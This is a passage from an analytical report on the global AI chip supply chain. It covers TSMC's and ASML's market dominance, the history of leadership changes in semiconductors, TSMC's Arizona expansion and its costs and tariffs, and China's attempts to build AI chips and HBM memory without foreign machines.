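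A manufacturer with a five-year order can build a fab with much less risk of running it half empty. A new entrant has to take that risk, because few customers will commit billions of dollars to a process that nobody has yet used at scale. TSMC is strong enough to choose among its customers. According to unnamed industry sources in a Chinese report cited by TechSpot, TSMC sets a credit limit for each customer and demands cash for any order above it.

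Customers also find it hard to switch foundries. Wei says that choosing a foundry's technology, trying it out on test chips and reaching volume production takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving, and some have moved faster. Nvidia used Samsung for its 2020 generation of gaming GPUs and TSMC for its data-centre chips, then moved the next gaming generation back to TSMC two years later. A big customer that already works with two foundries can shift between them with each new product, if the second foundry is good enough.

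A shortage can also push customers towards a rival. TSMC's packaging capacity is so tight that it limits customers' growth, and Wei said in July that he welcomed Intel's competing method, EMIB-T. Losing some packaging work to Intel need not hurt TSMC much, because the chips Intel packages may still contain TSMC's dies, and wafers are the larger part of TSMC's business.

### Why nobody has copied ASML

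TSMC has two rivals at the leading edge, but ASML has none in EUV lithography. Its machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser turns about 50,000 droplets of molten tin into plasma every second. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors. The source therefore has to be very powerful and the mirrors almost perfectly smooth.

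A rival to ASML would need its own light source, mirrors, vacuum system and moving stages, all accurate enough to work together. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors and supplies them only to ASML. ASML bought Cymer, the American company that developed the light source, in 2013.

A rival to ASML in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography would need chipmakers willing to spend years finding its machine's faults. ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006, and chipmakers started volume production with EUV only in 2018 and 2019. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once led the lithography market, also worked on EUV but gave up before the technology made any money.

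ASML might have struggled too without its customers' help. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23% of its shares for about €3.9 billion and put another €1.4 billion into its research. They had little reason to pay for a second supplier. The market is also small. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, nearly all of them to five companies. A competitor would have to recover billions of dollars in development costs from a share of those sales, while ASML has already recovered most of its own.

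ASML doesn't expect to meet demand for its machines through 2028, according to a TechSpot headline. The shortage may not attract a competitor, because a company that started now would almost certainly enter the market long after the shortage had ended. China has a stronger reason to try than any commercial investor because it cannot buy the machines.

ASML's customers still have some bargaining power. ASML's newest machine, High-NA, prints finer features, but TSMC is holding off on it because of the cost. TSMC can keep using its present EUV machines, with extra exposures where one is not enough. This limits what ASML can charge for a new machine, but it doesn't reduce chipmakers' reliance on ASML.

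### How earlier leaders lost their position

All these advantages favour the leading company, yet the lead has changed hands several times. In the table, each starting date marks the challenger's first serious effort, and some of the dates when the challenger took the lead are approximate.

| Market | Old leader | New leader | Challenger's start | Took the lead | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
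| Memory | United States | Japan | 1976 | about 1982 | 6 |
| Memory | Japan | South Korea | 1983 | 1992 (Samsung), about 1998 (country) | 9–15 |
| Lithography | Nikon | ASML | 1984 | about 2002 | 18 |
| Advanced logic | Intel | TSMC | 1987 | about 2018 | 31 |

Japan's challenge to American memory-chip makers began with a research programme that ran from 1976 to 1979. Five large electronics companies took part, and the government paid about two-fifths of the cost. The companies could also borrow cheaply from banks in their own business groups, so they kept building fabs when American companies cut back. When demand recovered in the late 1970s, the Americans could not make enough chips, and their customers tried Japanese ones. In 1980 a manager at Hewlett-Packard reported that memory chips from three Japanese suppliers failed far less often than those from three American ones. Intel, which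 had sold the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970, left the DRAM market in 1985.

South Korea then did much the same to Japan. Samsung entered the DRAM market in 1983 with a design licensed from Micron. It lost money in the mid-1980s slump but kept building, supported by state-directed credit and profits from the group's other businesses. Samsung was also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between Japan and the United States raised the price of Japanese chips. Meanwhile, Japanese manufacturers were making very durable memory for mainframes just as demand was moving to cheap personal computers. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. Elpida, which had combined most of Japan's remaining DRAM businesses, went bankrupt in 2012.

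TSMC took much longer to pass Intel. Taiwan's government provided almost half of its starting capital in 1987, and the Dutch company Philips contributed another quarter, along with technology. TSMC started well behind the leading edge. Its new idea was to make chips only for other companies rather than compete with Intel's processors. Designers could trust TSMC with their plans because it sold no chips of its own, and it could combine orders from hundreds of them. Those orders grew very large as smartphone sales surged, while Intel's fabs still depended mainly on sales of its own PC and server processors.

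Intel nevertheless kept its technical lead until it tried to shrink its 10-nanometre process unusually far with DUV machines. This meant exposing some layers many times, and too few of the chips worked. Volume production was delayed from about 2016 until 2019. TSMC's 7-nanometre process, which had a similar density, was ready in 2018. TSMC had also used DUV machines, so the main problem seems to have been how much Intel attempted at once. Intel was then slow to adopt EUV. It had been the largest investor in ASML's 2012 share sale, but it did not use EUV in volume production until 2023.

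State funding was important in both memory cases and in the founding of TSMC. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) finds that government support, mostly subsidies, played an important part in the industry's development. But subsidies were not enough on their own, since many governments have paid for fabs that never came close to the leading edge.

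### How long a leader can expect to last

Changes in leadership usually required both a rival that had slowly caught up and errors by the leader. Intel's delay mattered because TSMC had spent three decades getting close enough to profit from it. ASML's EUV machines were more than ten years late, a far longer delay than Intel's, but ASML lost little because Nikon and Canon had dropped out.

TSMC is less secure than ASML in this respect. Samsung and Intel both had 2-nanometre products on sale before it did, so they could probably take some of its orders if it had serious trouble with a node. But they lack volume, and when the leading chipmaker stumbled in the 2010s, several years passed before much business moved. If TSMC makes no such mistake, its lead will probably last into the 2030s. If Wei's estimate of five to seven years is right, even an experienced manufacturer starting on a new process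 today would not reach high volume before about late 2031.

The mistake could also be a bad investment decision. TSMC is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five, according to 张. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but told analysts that he could not rule out a dip before then. In a deep slump, TSMC would have many half-empty fabs. It has the cash to survive one, but memory makers in the 1970s and 1980s lost their lead partly because they cut investment in a downturn while a rival kept spending.

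These four cases are a small sample, and the leader lost in all of them. Leaders also commonly stay ahead for a long time. Samsung was the largest DRAM maker from 1992 until early 2025, when SK Hynix overtook it for a time because Samsung had fallen behind in high-bandwidth memory. Far fewer companies now challenge the leaders, which should make changes of leader rarer. But governments are offering more money than in the 1980s, and they have a stronger motive.

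A change of leader would not necessarily spread production. When Japan lost the memory market, most of it went to South Korea, where two companies still dominate. *Silicon Triangle* (Diamond, Ellis and Schell, 2023) reports that the US share of world chip fabrication fell from 37% in 1999 to 12%, although the industry's own figures date the 37% share to 1990. The American decline was more gradual than Japan's, but much of the lost share also went to a few places in East Asia. If Samsung overtook TSMC, the world would depend less on Taiwan but hardly less on a single company. Production is more likely to spread if TSMC keeps its lead and builds more of its fabs abroad.

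## How far new fabs outside Taiwan spread production

TSMC plans about a dozen factories in Arizona, and as of December 2026 one is making chips. The company has the money to build the others, but the work will continue into the 2030s. TSMC is also building more than twice as many new plants in Taiwan as abroad.

### What runs in Arizona now

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has been in volume production since late 2024. It uses N4, a 4-nanometre process from the same family as TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), though a single phone or watch can contain several. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that AMD has shipped millions of processors from Arizona. The fab's capacity is growing 1.8-fold this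 year.

The other fabs are at very different stages. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) is the source for the third fab's machine installation dates and the fourth fab's status.

| Plant | Process | State in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | N4 | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | N3 (3 nm) | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
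| Fab 3 | N2 and A16 (2 nm class) | Under construction, machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fab 4 | N2 and A16 | Early work on the site | No public date |
| Fab 5 | Not specified | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No public date |
| Fab 6 | Not specified | Planned | No public date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No public date |

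One working fab could still matter a lot for AI, because AI chips need few wafers. A wafer fits about 64 dies of eight square centimetres, roughly the size of the two dies in each Blackwell GPU. At the lower of the two defect densities used earlier, about 43 of the 64 would work, enough for 21 GPUs. Ten thousand wafers a month would supply about 2.5 million GPUs a year. Nvidia showed its first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, but its next generation, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometre process that the site won't offer until 2027.

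TSMC's investment pledges for the site are less informative than the table. The pledge grew from $12 billion in 2020 to more than $65 billion in 2024 and $165 billion in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). In July 2026 the company added $100 billion, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei mentioned $100 billion again at the December groundbreaking, and President Trump told the audience that the total was now $365 billion. TSMC then said that Wei had meant the July money and that the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House stood by $365 billion, but TSMC's figure is the better one to use because the company is paying.

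Wei told analysts in July that the extra $100 billion would probably pay for "four or more" plants, including packaging, but that TSMC had no firm schedule because the pace would depend on the market. The planned total of $265 billion is more than four times what the company will spend on capacity worldwide this year. Analysts expect that annual budget to reach about $75 billion in 2027. If a third of that amount went to Arizona every year, spending the full $265 billion would take more than ten years.

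### From groundbreaking to volume production

TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production about three and a half years later. The second, which it started in late 2022, will have taken nearly five years. TSMC originally planned to begin production there in 2026, then pushed the date back to 2028 before bringing it forward again. It finished the building in 2025 and has since had to install the machines, get the line to produce working chips consistently, and wait for customers to test their own designs on it.

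At the same pace, the fifth fab would reach volume production between mid-2030 and late 2031. TSMC has learned from its early trouble in Arizona and may now build faster there, but it can still build much faster at home. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of that month's earnings call. That is less than two years from announcement to output, although TSMC may have started preparing the site earlier.

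The newest processes also reach Arizona late. TSMC began volume production at 3 nanometres in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before the planned start in Phoenix. TechNode reported that 2-nanometre production started in Taiwan in the fourth quarter of 2025. Arizona is due to follow by the end of the decade. By then Taiwan should be making A14, the next generation, which TSMC has scheduled for 2028. TSMC says it will eventually bring A14 to Phoenix too but hasn't said when.

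Taiwan's government wants to preserve a gap of this kind. In late 2025 officials described an "N−2" rule, under which TSMC may use abroad only processes at least two generations behind its best at home. The rule's strictness depends on how officials count generations. If they count only full generations in volume production, Arizona's 3-nanometre line will be one generation behind Taiwan when it opens in 2027, and the rule would forbid it. The line will be two generations behind if they also count processes still in development, which include A14. The project is going ahead with the government's knowledge, so officials presumably count processes in development or do something similar.

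The rule probably has little effect on TSMC's plans for this decade, because the company prefers to start production near Hsinchu, where the engineers who developed the process can fix problems. The rule would matter more if the US government or a large customer pressed TSMC to start a new process in both countries at once.

### What it costs to make chips in Arizona

Estimates of the extra cost range from under 10% to 50%, partly because they measure different things. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost about 50% more than in Taiwan. In 2025 Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights put the extra cost of processing a wafer in Arizona at less than 10%, because machines account for most of the cost and their price hardly varies by country. That July Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said her company's Arizona chips would cost between 5% and 20% more. Su's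 figure is the price AMD pays, which depends on bargaining as well as the cost of production. Wei says TSMC's prices vary with the technology and where the chips are made, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

TSMC's accounts offer a harder measure. The company expects its newer overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points in later years as more American fabs start up. If those fabs bring in a share *f* of revenue, the reduction *d* is:

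*d* = *f* × (margin in Taiwan − margin overseas)

If *f* is 10%, a 2-point reduction means that the overseas margin is 20 points lower than in Taiwan. With the company's overall margin at about 66%, TSMC would be spending about 52 cents for each dollar of sales overseas and 32 cents in Taiwan, a difference of more than 60%. This result is sensitive to *f*, which is only a guess here, and it includes start-up costs that will fade. Still, it suggests that the true gap today is closer to Chang's estimate than to Hutcheson's, which leaves out much of the cost of running a new site.

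The American subsidiary's profits show how large those start-up costs can be. It earned NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025, its second profitable quarter in a row, according to TrendForce. Taiwan News reported that its profit fell to NT$41 million (about $1.3 million) the next quarter as spending on the second fab rose.

AI companies can easily afford to pay more for wafers. Memory makes up roughly half or more of a B200's $6,400 production cost. Even if wafers accounted for all the rest, a 20% higher wafer price would add about $640, or 2% of a $30,000 selling price. A maker of cheap phone chips would find the same increase much harder to afford.

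### Subsidies, tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

The United States uses both payments and threats to attract fabs. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, it promised TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants, paid as the company meets construction and production targets. Grant recipients cannot substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. Intel had a grant too, but in 2025 the government converted most of its support for Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company.

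A tax credit is now worth far more to TSMC than the grant. In 2025 Congress raised the credit from 25% to 35% of what a company spends on a fab and its machines. On a $20 billion fab, that could come to $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant. After that change, the credit covered only projects that began construction by the end of 2026. That deadline may help explain why TSMC held a groundbreaking in December for a fab with no production date.

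The United States uses the threat of tariffs to draw chip production to the country. In January 2026 it placed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, exempting those going into American data centres, and said that a broader tariff might follow. It also reached an agreement with Taiwan that month. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit for their suppliers and other businesses. In return, Taiwan got a lower general tariff and a tariff allowance for its chips.

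How many chips a company can import without paying the special chip tariff depends on how much it builds in America. While a fab is under construction, the limit is 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times, so the company has to keep building to keep the larger allowance. A company building a fab for 30,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 75,000 a month during construction and 45,000 afterward.

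Once a company has finished all its fabs, it has to make 40% of the chips it supplies to the American market in the United States, or 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), to avoid the tariff entirely. About 70% of TSMC's revenue comes from American customers, according to NPR's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan*. If all the chips those customers buy entered the country, TSMC would have to make 40% of them there, equal to 28% of its total business. The real requirement is lower because many of these chips go into phones and servers sold elsewhere. The allowance also saves companies little while the tariff has such wide exemptions.

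None of these measures limits what TSMC builds in Taiwan. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told NPR that the company is expanding in Arizona because customers want American-made chips, and denied that politics was the reason. He also said that Taiwan is a small island with limited land, water and power, a motive that would still apply after a change of government in Washington.

### Why Taiwan's share falls slowly

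TSMC is adding capacity faster in Taiwan than in Arizona. All five of the 2-nanometre fabs now starting up are in Taiwan, and the company expects its total capacity for that family of processes to more than double in 2027. Two more 3-nanometre fabs are due in Tainan by mid-2028. Over the next several years, the company plans to build 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas.

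Suppose a company has 20 fabs of equal size in Taiwan and one abroad. It then builds 13 more in Taiwan and six more abroad.

| | Taiwan | Abroad | Taiwan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| After | 33 | 7 | 82.5% |

Foreign production has grown sevenfold, but Taiwan's share has fallen by less than 13 percentage points. If the company kept putting 13 of every 19 units of new capacity in Taiwan, Taiwan's share would approach 68% but never fall below it. The share of new capacity going abroad is therefore a better guide to where production is heading than the growth rate of a foreign site.

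In April 2025 Wei said that Arizona would have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below once the company completed its plan, then worth $165 billion. By January 2026 TSMC was speaking of a "significant" share there, with Taiwan still the main base, according to a summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC plans to increase this capacity by 70% a year through 2028. At that rate, the 90,000 wafers a month expected by the end of 2026 would grow to 260,000 by the end of 2028, nearly all in Taiwan. To hold 30% of the combined total, Arizona would need 43% as much capacity as Taiwan (0.3/0.7), or about 111,000 wafers a month.

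If an Arizona fab can process 25,000 wafers a month, which is a guess, the third to sixth fabs together would provide 100,000, or 28% of the total, close to Wei's figure. But Arizona would reach that share only if Taiwan stopped adding this capacity after 2028 while Arizona caught up, and TSMC is already building a new site in Taichung for A14. The fabs paid for by the extra $100 billion could offset the capacity added in Taiwan, so 30% is a reasonable target for the mid-2030s, but not a forecast for 2030, when Arizona may have only one or two fabs working at 2 nanometres.

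In March 2025, TrendForce forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity would fall from 66% in 2024 to 58% by 2030, with 22% in the United States. That was before TSMC announced its latest expansions in the two countries. The newest Arizona fabs will come too late to affect the 2030 figures, but the extra 3-nanometre fabs in Tainan will be ready in time, so Taiwan's share may end up in the low 60s instead. Rapid growth in China would lower Taiwan's share, because TrendForce defines "advanced" broadly.

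In 2030, Taiwan may account for about four-fifths of TSMC's production on the processes used for leading AI chips. This estimate assumes that TSMC roughly follows its current plans and that its fabs are similar in size. In 2024, American officials expected Arizona to make about a fifth of the world's most advanced chips by 2030, according to NPR. That now looks optimistic for TSMC's Arizona fabs alone, though Intel's fabs there could bring the state closer to a fifth.

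### Intel, Samsung and Rapidus

Intel has a fab in Arizona that can make 2-nanometre-class chips on its 18A process. Once fully equipped, the fab should have nearly half the capacity that TSMC is expected to have for such chips by the end of 2026. The United States therefore depends on Taiwan less for capacity than for suppliers that AI companies use. Intel's fab mostly makes the company's own PC and server processors. Its foundry business earns little from outside customers, and most of that comes from packaging.

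None of TSMC's rivals regularly publishes its yields, so outsiders have to rely on hints. In October 2025 Intel's finance chief said that the yield of its 18A process was good enough to supply the company's products but too low for a normal profit margin. Intel can bear that on its own chips, but low yield would hurt a foundry customer with a large AI die more. Nvidia bought $5 billion of Intel shares in 2025 as part of an agreement to develop products together, but the agreement did not commit Nvidia to using Intel's fabs.

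Samsung had slowed work on its fab in Taylor, Texas, because it lacked customers. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips to be made there through 2033, mainly for cars and robots. With a guaranteed buyer, Samsung can afford to equip the fab and gain experience on large orders. But a single customer with its own designs is weak evidence that Nvidia or Google would trust the process with their main products.

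Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, also plans a chip factory called Terafab. Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC ran the plant. TSMC was also assessing sites in Texas. A deal would put more production in the United States but leave the world just as reliant on TSMC.

The most ambitious newcomer is Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government support and technology from IBM. It made its first 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025 at its plant in Hokkaido and aims for volume production in 2027. Most fabs move wafers in batches of 25, but many machines process one wafer at a time, so the rest of the batch waits. Rapidus plans to process wafers individually at every step, which should deliver finished chips sooner but uses expensive machines less efficiently. This could suit customers who want small orders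 quickly, but it won't by itself give Rapidus the volume it needs to find and fix defects as fast as TSMC. Rapidus has no record of mass production, so it is unlikely to make many leading AI chips this decade.

TSMC may contribute more to Japan's advanced production. Its first fab in Kumamoto makes 28- and 22-nanometre chips. TSMC planned the second for 7-nanometre-class chips but switched to 3 nanometres because of demand. Earlier this year, Tom's Hardware listed construction there as stalled, but in October TSMC said the project was on course for volume production in 2028. If it meets that schedule, Japan will be the second country outside Taiwan where TSMC makes chips suitable for current AI hardware.

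Germany won't soon join the countries that make advanced AI chips. TSMC's fab in Dresden, under construction since August 2024, will make chips at 28 to 12 nanometres for cars and industrial equipment. It will make European carmakers less vulnerable to a chip shortage like the one in 2021, but it won't be able to make competitive AI accelerators.

### Packaging and memory

A logic die made in Phoenix must be joined to high-bandwidth memory before a data centre can use it. Nvidia's first Arizona-made Blackwell dies had to go to Taiwan for this step. TSMC has 11 advanced packaging sites there and is expanding several. One, a former display factory in Tainan, was expected to reach more than 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona is at an early stage, and according to GeekRadar, the company hasn't said which chips the plant will handle or when.

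Other companies may fill part of the packaging gap sooner. Amkor, an American packaging company, began building a $7 billion site near TSMC's fabs in October 2025 and plans to start production in early 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but a customer would have to design its chip for Intel's method and test the result before ordering in volume.

Memory production is further behind. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana, due to start packaging HBM in 2028, but the plant will stack memory dies made in South Korea. Even Micron, a US company, makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. Its new fab in Idaho should produce its first wafers around mid-2027, and it also plans to package HBM in the United States.

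By about 2029, a company could probably have an AI chip made entirely in the United States, with logic dies from TSMC's fabs in Phoenix, memory from Micron and packaging by Amkor or Intel. The first such chips will be made in small numbers, using a process at least a generation behind the best in Taiwan. Before then, most AI chips with logic dies made in Arizona will depend on South Korea for memory and on Taiwan for packaging, so a fab in Phoenix does little to protect AI companies from a disruption in either place.

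## How far China can replace foreign chips

Because of American export restrictions, China is trying to do every step of AI chip production at home. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, shipped 572,000 of them in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Even so, Chinese factories will probably supply only a few percent of the world's new compute until at least 2028. The main constraint for now is a shortage of memory.

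### Making advanced chips without EUV

SMIC makes most of the logic dies for Huawei's newest chips. It can't buy EUV machines, so it prints with DUV light. A single DUV exposure can't print lines as close together as a 7-nanometre process needs. SMIC therefore uses multipatterning, which splits the pattern for a fine layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another, with extra etching steps in between.

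A layer that needs four exposures takes up a machine four times as long as a layer that needs one. The exposures also have to line up to within a few nanometres, and each one adds a risk of spoiling the chip. If a chip has 15 fine layers and each exposure leaves 99.5% of dies intact, 93% of the dies survive with one exposure per layer, but only 74% survive with four.

SMIC's reported yield at 7 nanometres was below 50% in mid-2025, compared with 90% at TSMC (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). If a wafer cost the same at both companies, a working die from SMIC would cost at least 1.8 times as much as one from TSMC. SMIC's wafers probably cost more too, because they take extra steps to make. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area than its current best, and Epoch AI expects the company to stay at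 roughly half of TSMC's transistor density until 2030.

Low yield makes Huawei's chips expensive, but it doesn't by itself explain why there are so few of them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that SMIC will be able to process about 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. A wafer holds about 140 of Huawei's current dies. If half work, each wafer yields 35 chips with two dies each. A million chips a year would then take about 2,400 wafers a month, or 4% of that capacity. Huawei is also equipping its own fabs.

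The supply of logic dies may be tighter than this suggests. In September 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said that China's advanced chipmaking capacity could not meet demand from both phones and AI, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Huawei's AI chips have to share production lines with phone processors and other companies' AI chips. The real yield of Huawei's dies could also be well below 50%.

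### China's own EUV machine

Yu also said that China still relies on DUV and is developing its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

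Even if a prototype produced a working chip, volume production would still be far off. ASML needed about 12 years to get from its first research machines to chipmakers' first volume production with EUV. Chinese engineers already know that the technology works and roughly how. If they took half as long as ASML, counting from 2025, they would reach volume production around 2031. Epoch AI also doubts that Chinese EUV machines will arrive before 2030. The machines are therefore unlikely to affect how many AI chips China makes this decade, but they could matter a great deal in the 2030s.

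### CXMT and the shortage of memory

China's leading memory maker, CXMT, started much as Samsung's memory business did, with licensed foreign technology and investors who tolerated long losses. It licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German company that went bankrupt in 2009. The city of Hefei paid about 80% of the cost of CXMT's first phase in 2016, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, and by the end of 2026 it should be able to process about 350,000 wafers a month, slightly fewer than Micron.

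Almost all of those wafers become ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect that number to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

HBM is much harder to make than ordinary memory. By the same estimates, about 35% of the memory dies work and about 70% of eight-die stacks survive assembly, so the overall yield is only about 25% (0.35 × 0.70). Better AI chips need stacks of twelve dies. If every added die carries the same risk, about 59% of those stacks would survive assembly.

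CXMT also has little commercial reason to switch from ordinary memory to HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as much data as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a higher margin. The prospectus for CXMT's share sale lists no HBM project. The state owns a large part of the company and could push it to make more HBM, but SemiAnalysis already assumes some such pressure in its forecast.

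Huawei has grown despite this shortage because it stockpiled foreign parts. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, before American restrictions took full effect at the end of 2024. Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Analysts who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026.

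### How Huawei designs around the shortage

An AI model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so each time it fetches the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory, it can use them for many calculations. In the second, called decode, the chip generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to fetch the weights again for each one. Decode therefore needs much faster memory than prefill.

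Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR, for prefill, seems to use memory similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT can make in large numbers. The 950DT, for decode and training, uses HBM. This design saves scarce HBM for the work that most needs it. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, and the 950DT's moves 4. If a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes, the 950PR can read them at most 16 times a second and the 950DT at most 40 times.

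The 950DT may be worse value than it first appeared. At the price of about $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed, the chip would offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, an upgraded Blackwell GPU. By September 2026, sellers were quoting more than 250,000 yuan (roughly $35,000), according to a Reuters report relayed by Huxiu. At that price, the 950DT offers only a little over half the B300's memory speed per dollar. The quotes had risen 20–50% in two months, mainly because of the cost of HBM.

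### Linking thousands of weak chips

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72. The SuperPoD's rated computing power is about equal to that of 25 NVL72 racks with B200 chips.

In an NVL72, every GPU can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all are communicating at once. Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD, so data going to a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which can become congested. Each chip can send a terabyte a second into this network, but Huawei hasn't published how much can travel from one end to the other, so outsiders can't tell how much of the system's rated computing power a large training run could use.

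Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 systems with the older 910C chips and that systems with the newer 950 chips are in commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each of the older systems has the standard 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs, which is plausible given how many Huawei has made. But the 950DT systems, which are meant for training, were still in testing. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in a briefing summarised by Huawei (2026) that he expected large-scale supply to start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

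### Software

Most AI developers write for CUDA, a programming system that Nvidia has improved for more than fifteen years. Developers have often described Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has tried to make switching easier by giving its Ascend 950 chips hardware that supports the programming style used for Nvidia's chips.

Chinese AI companies have begun to make it easier to switch to Huawei's chips. In September 2026 DeepSeek, whose attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips had failed, released software that lets programmers use the same commands on Nvidia and Huawei hardware, Huxiu reports. Developers still need to tune and test each model, but they have less code to rewrite. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm, argues that newer programming languages are removing much of Nvidia's advantage. He has an interest in saying so,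 but DeepSeek's release is some evidence for his view.

China can probably close the gap fastest in software, because it needs no restricted machines. Chinese developers have few chips to spare, so they have a strong incentive to fix whatever slows them down. Better software can get more work out of each chip, but it can't increase the number of chips. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) cites analysts who say Chinese developers still often use American chips to train models.

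### Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a model that puts Huawei's 2026 compute production at less than 4% of Nvidia's. The model multiplies the number of chips each company makes by their average computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's 5.9 million chips average 3.9 H100e each, for a total of 23 million H100e, while Huawei's 1.5 million chips average 0.59, for a total of 880,000. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, its production would reach only 6% of Nvidia's.

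The number of Huawei chips is the sum of the chips attributed to each of its memory sources. The chip counts in the table come from Epoch AI, and the H100e figures are calculated from the chips' published specifications.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary Chinese memory | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
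| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign memory account for more than 40% of the compute, and those with Chinese HBM for about 14%. Huawei has become less dependent on foreign suppliers by replacing TSMC's large dies with smaller ones from SMIC, but this has lowered the rated speed of its chips, and the 950 is rated slower than the older 910C.

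Epoch AI then asks what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 the answer is only about 120,000 H100e, nearly 200 times less than Nvidia. This gap is the product of two ratios:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

| Year | Usable HBM | Compute per gigabyte | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

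Memory is the tightest limit in 2026 because SMIC can make many more logic dies than CXMT can supply with HBM. By 2028, CXMT should be using far more wafers for HBM and wasting fewer of them. But Nvidia will also be selling much faster chips, with nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. Weak chips will then hold Huawei back about as much as scarce memory does. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about a million H100s with Chinese HBM in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

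Epoch AI also worked through an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100e a year, but that is only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, and Nvidia's output will presumably have grown by 2030.

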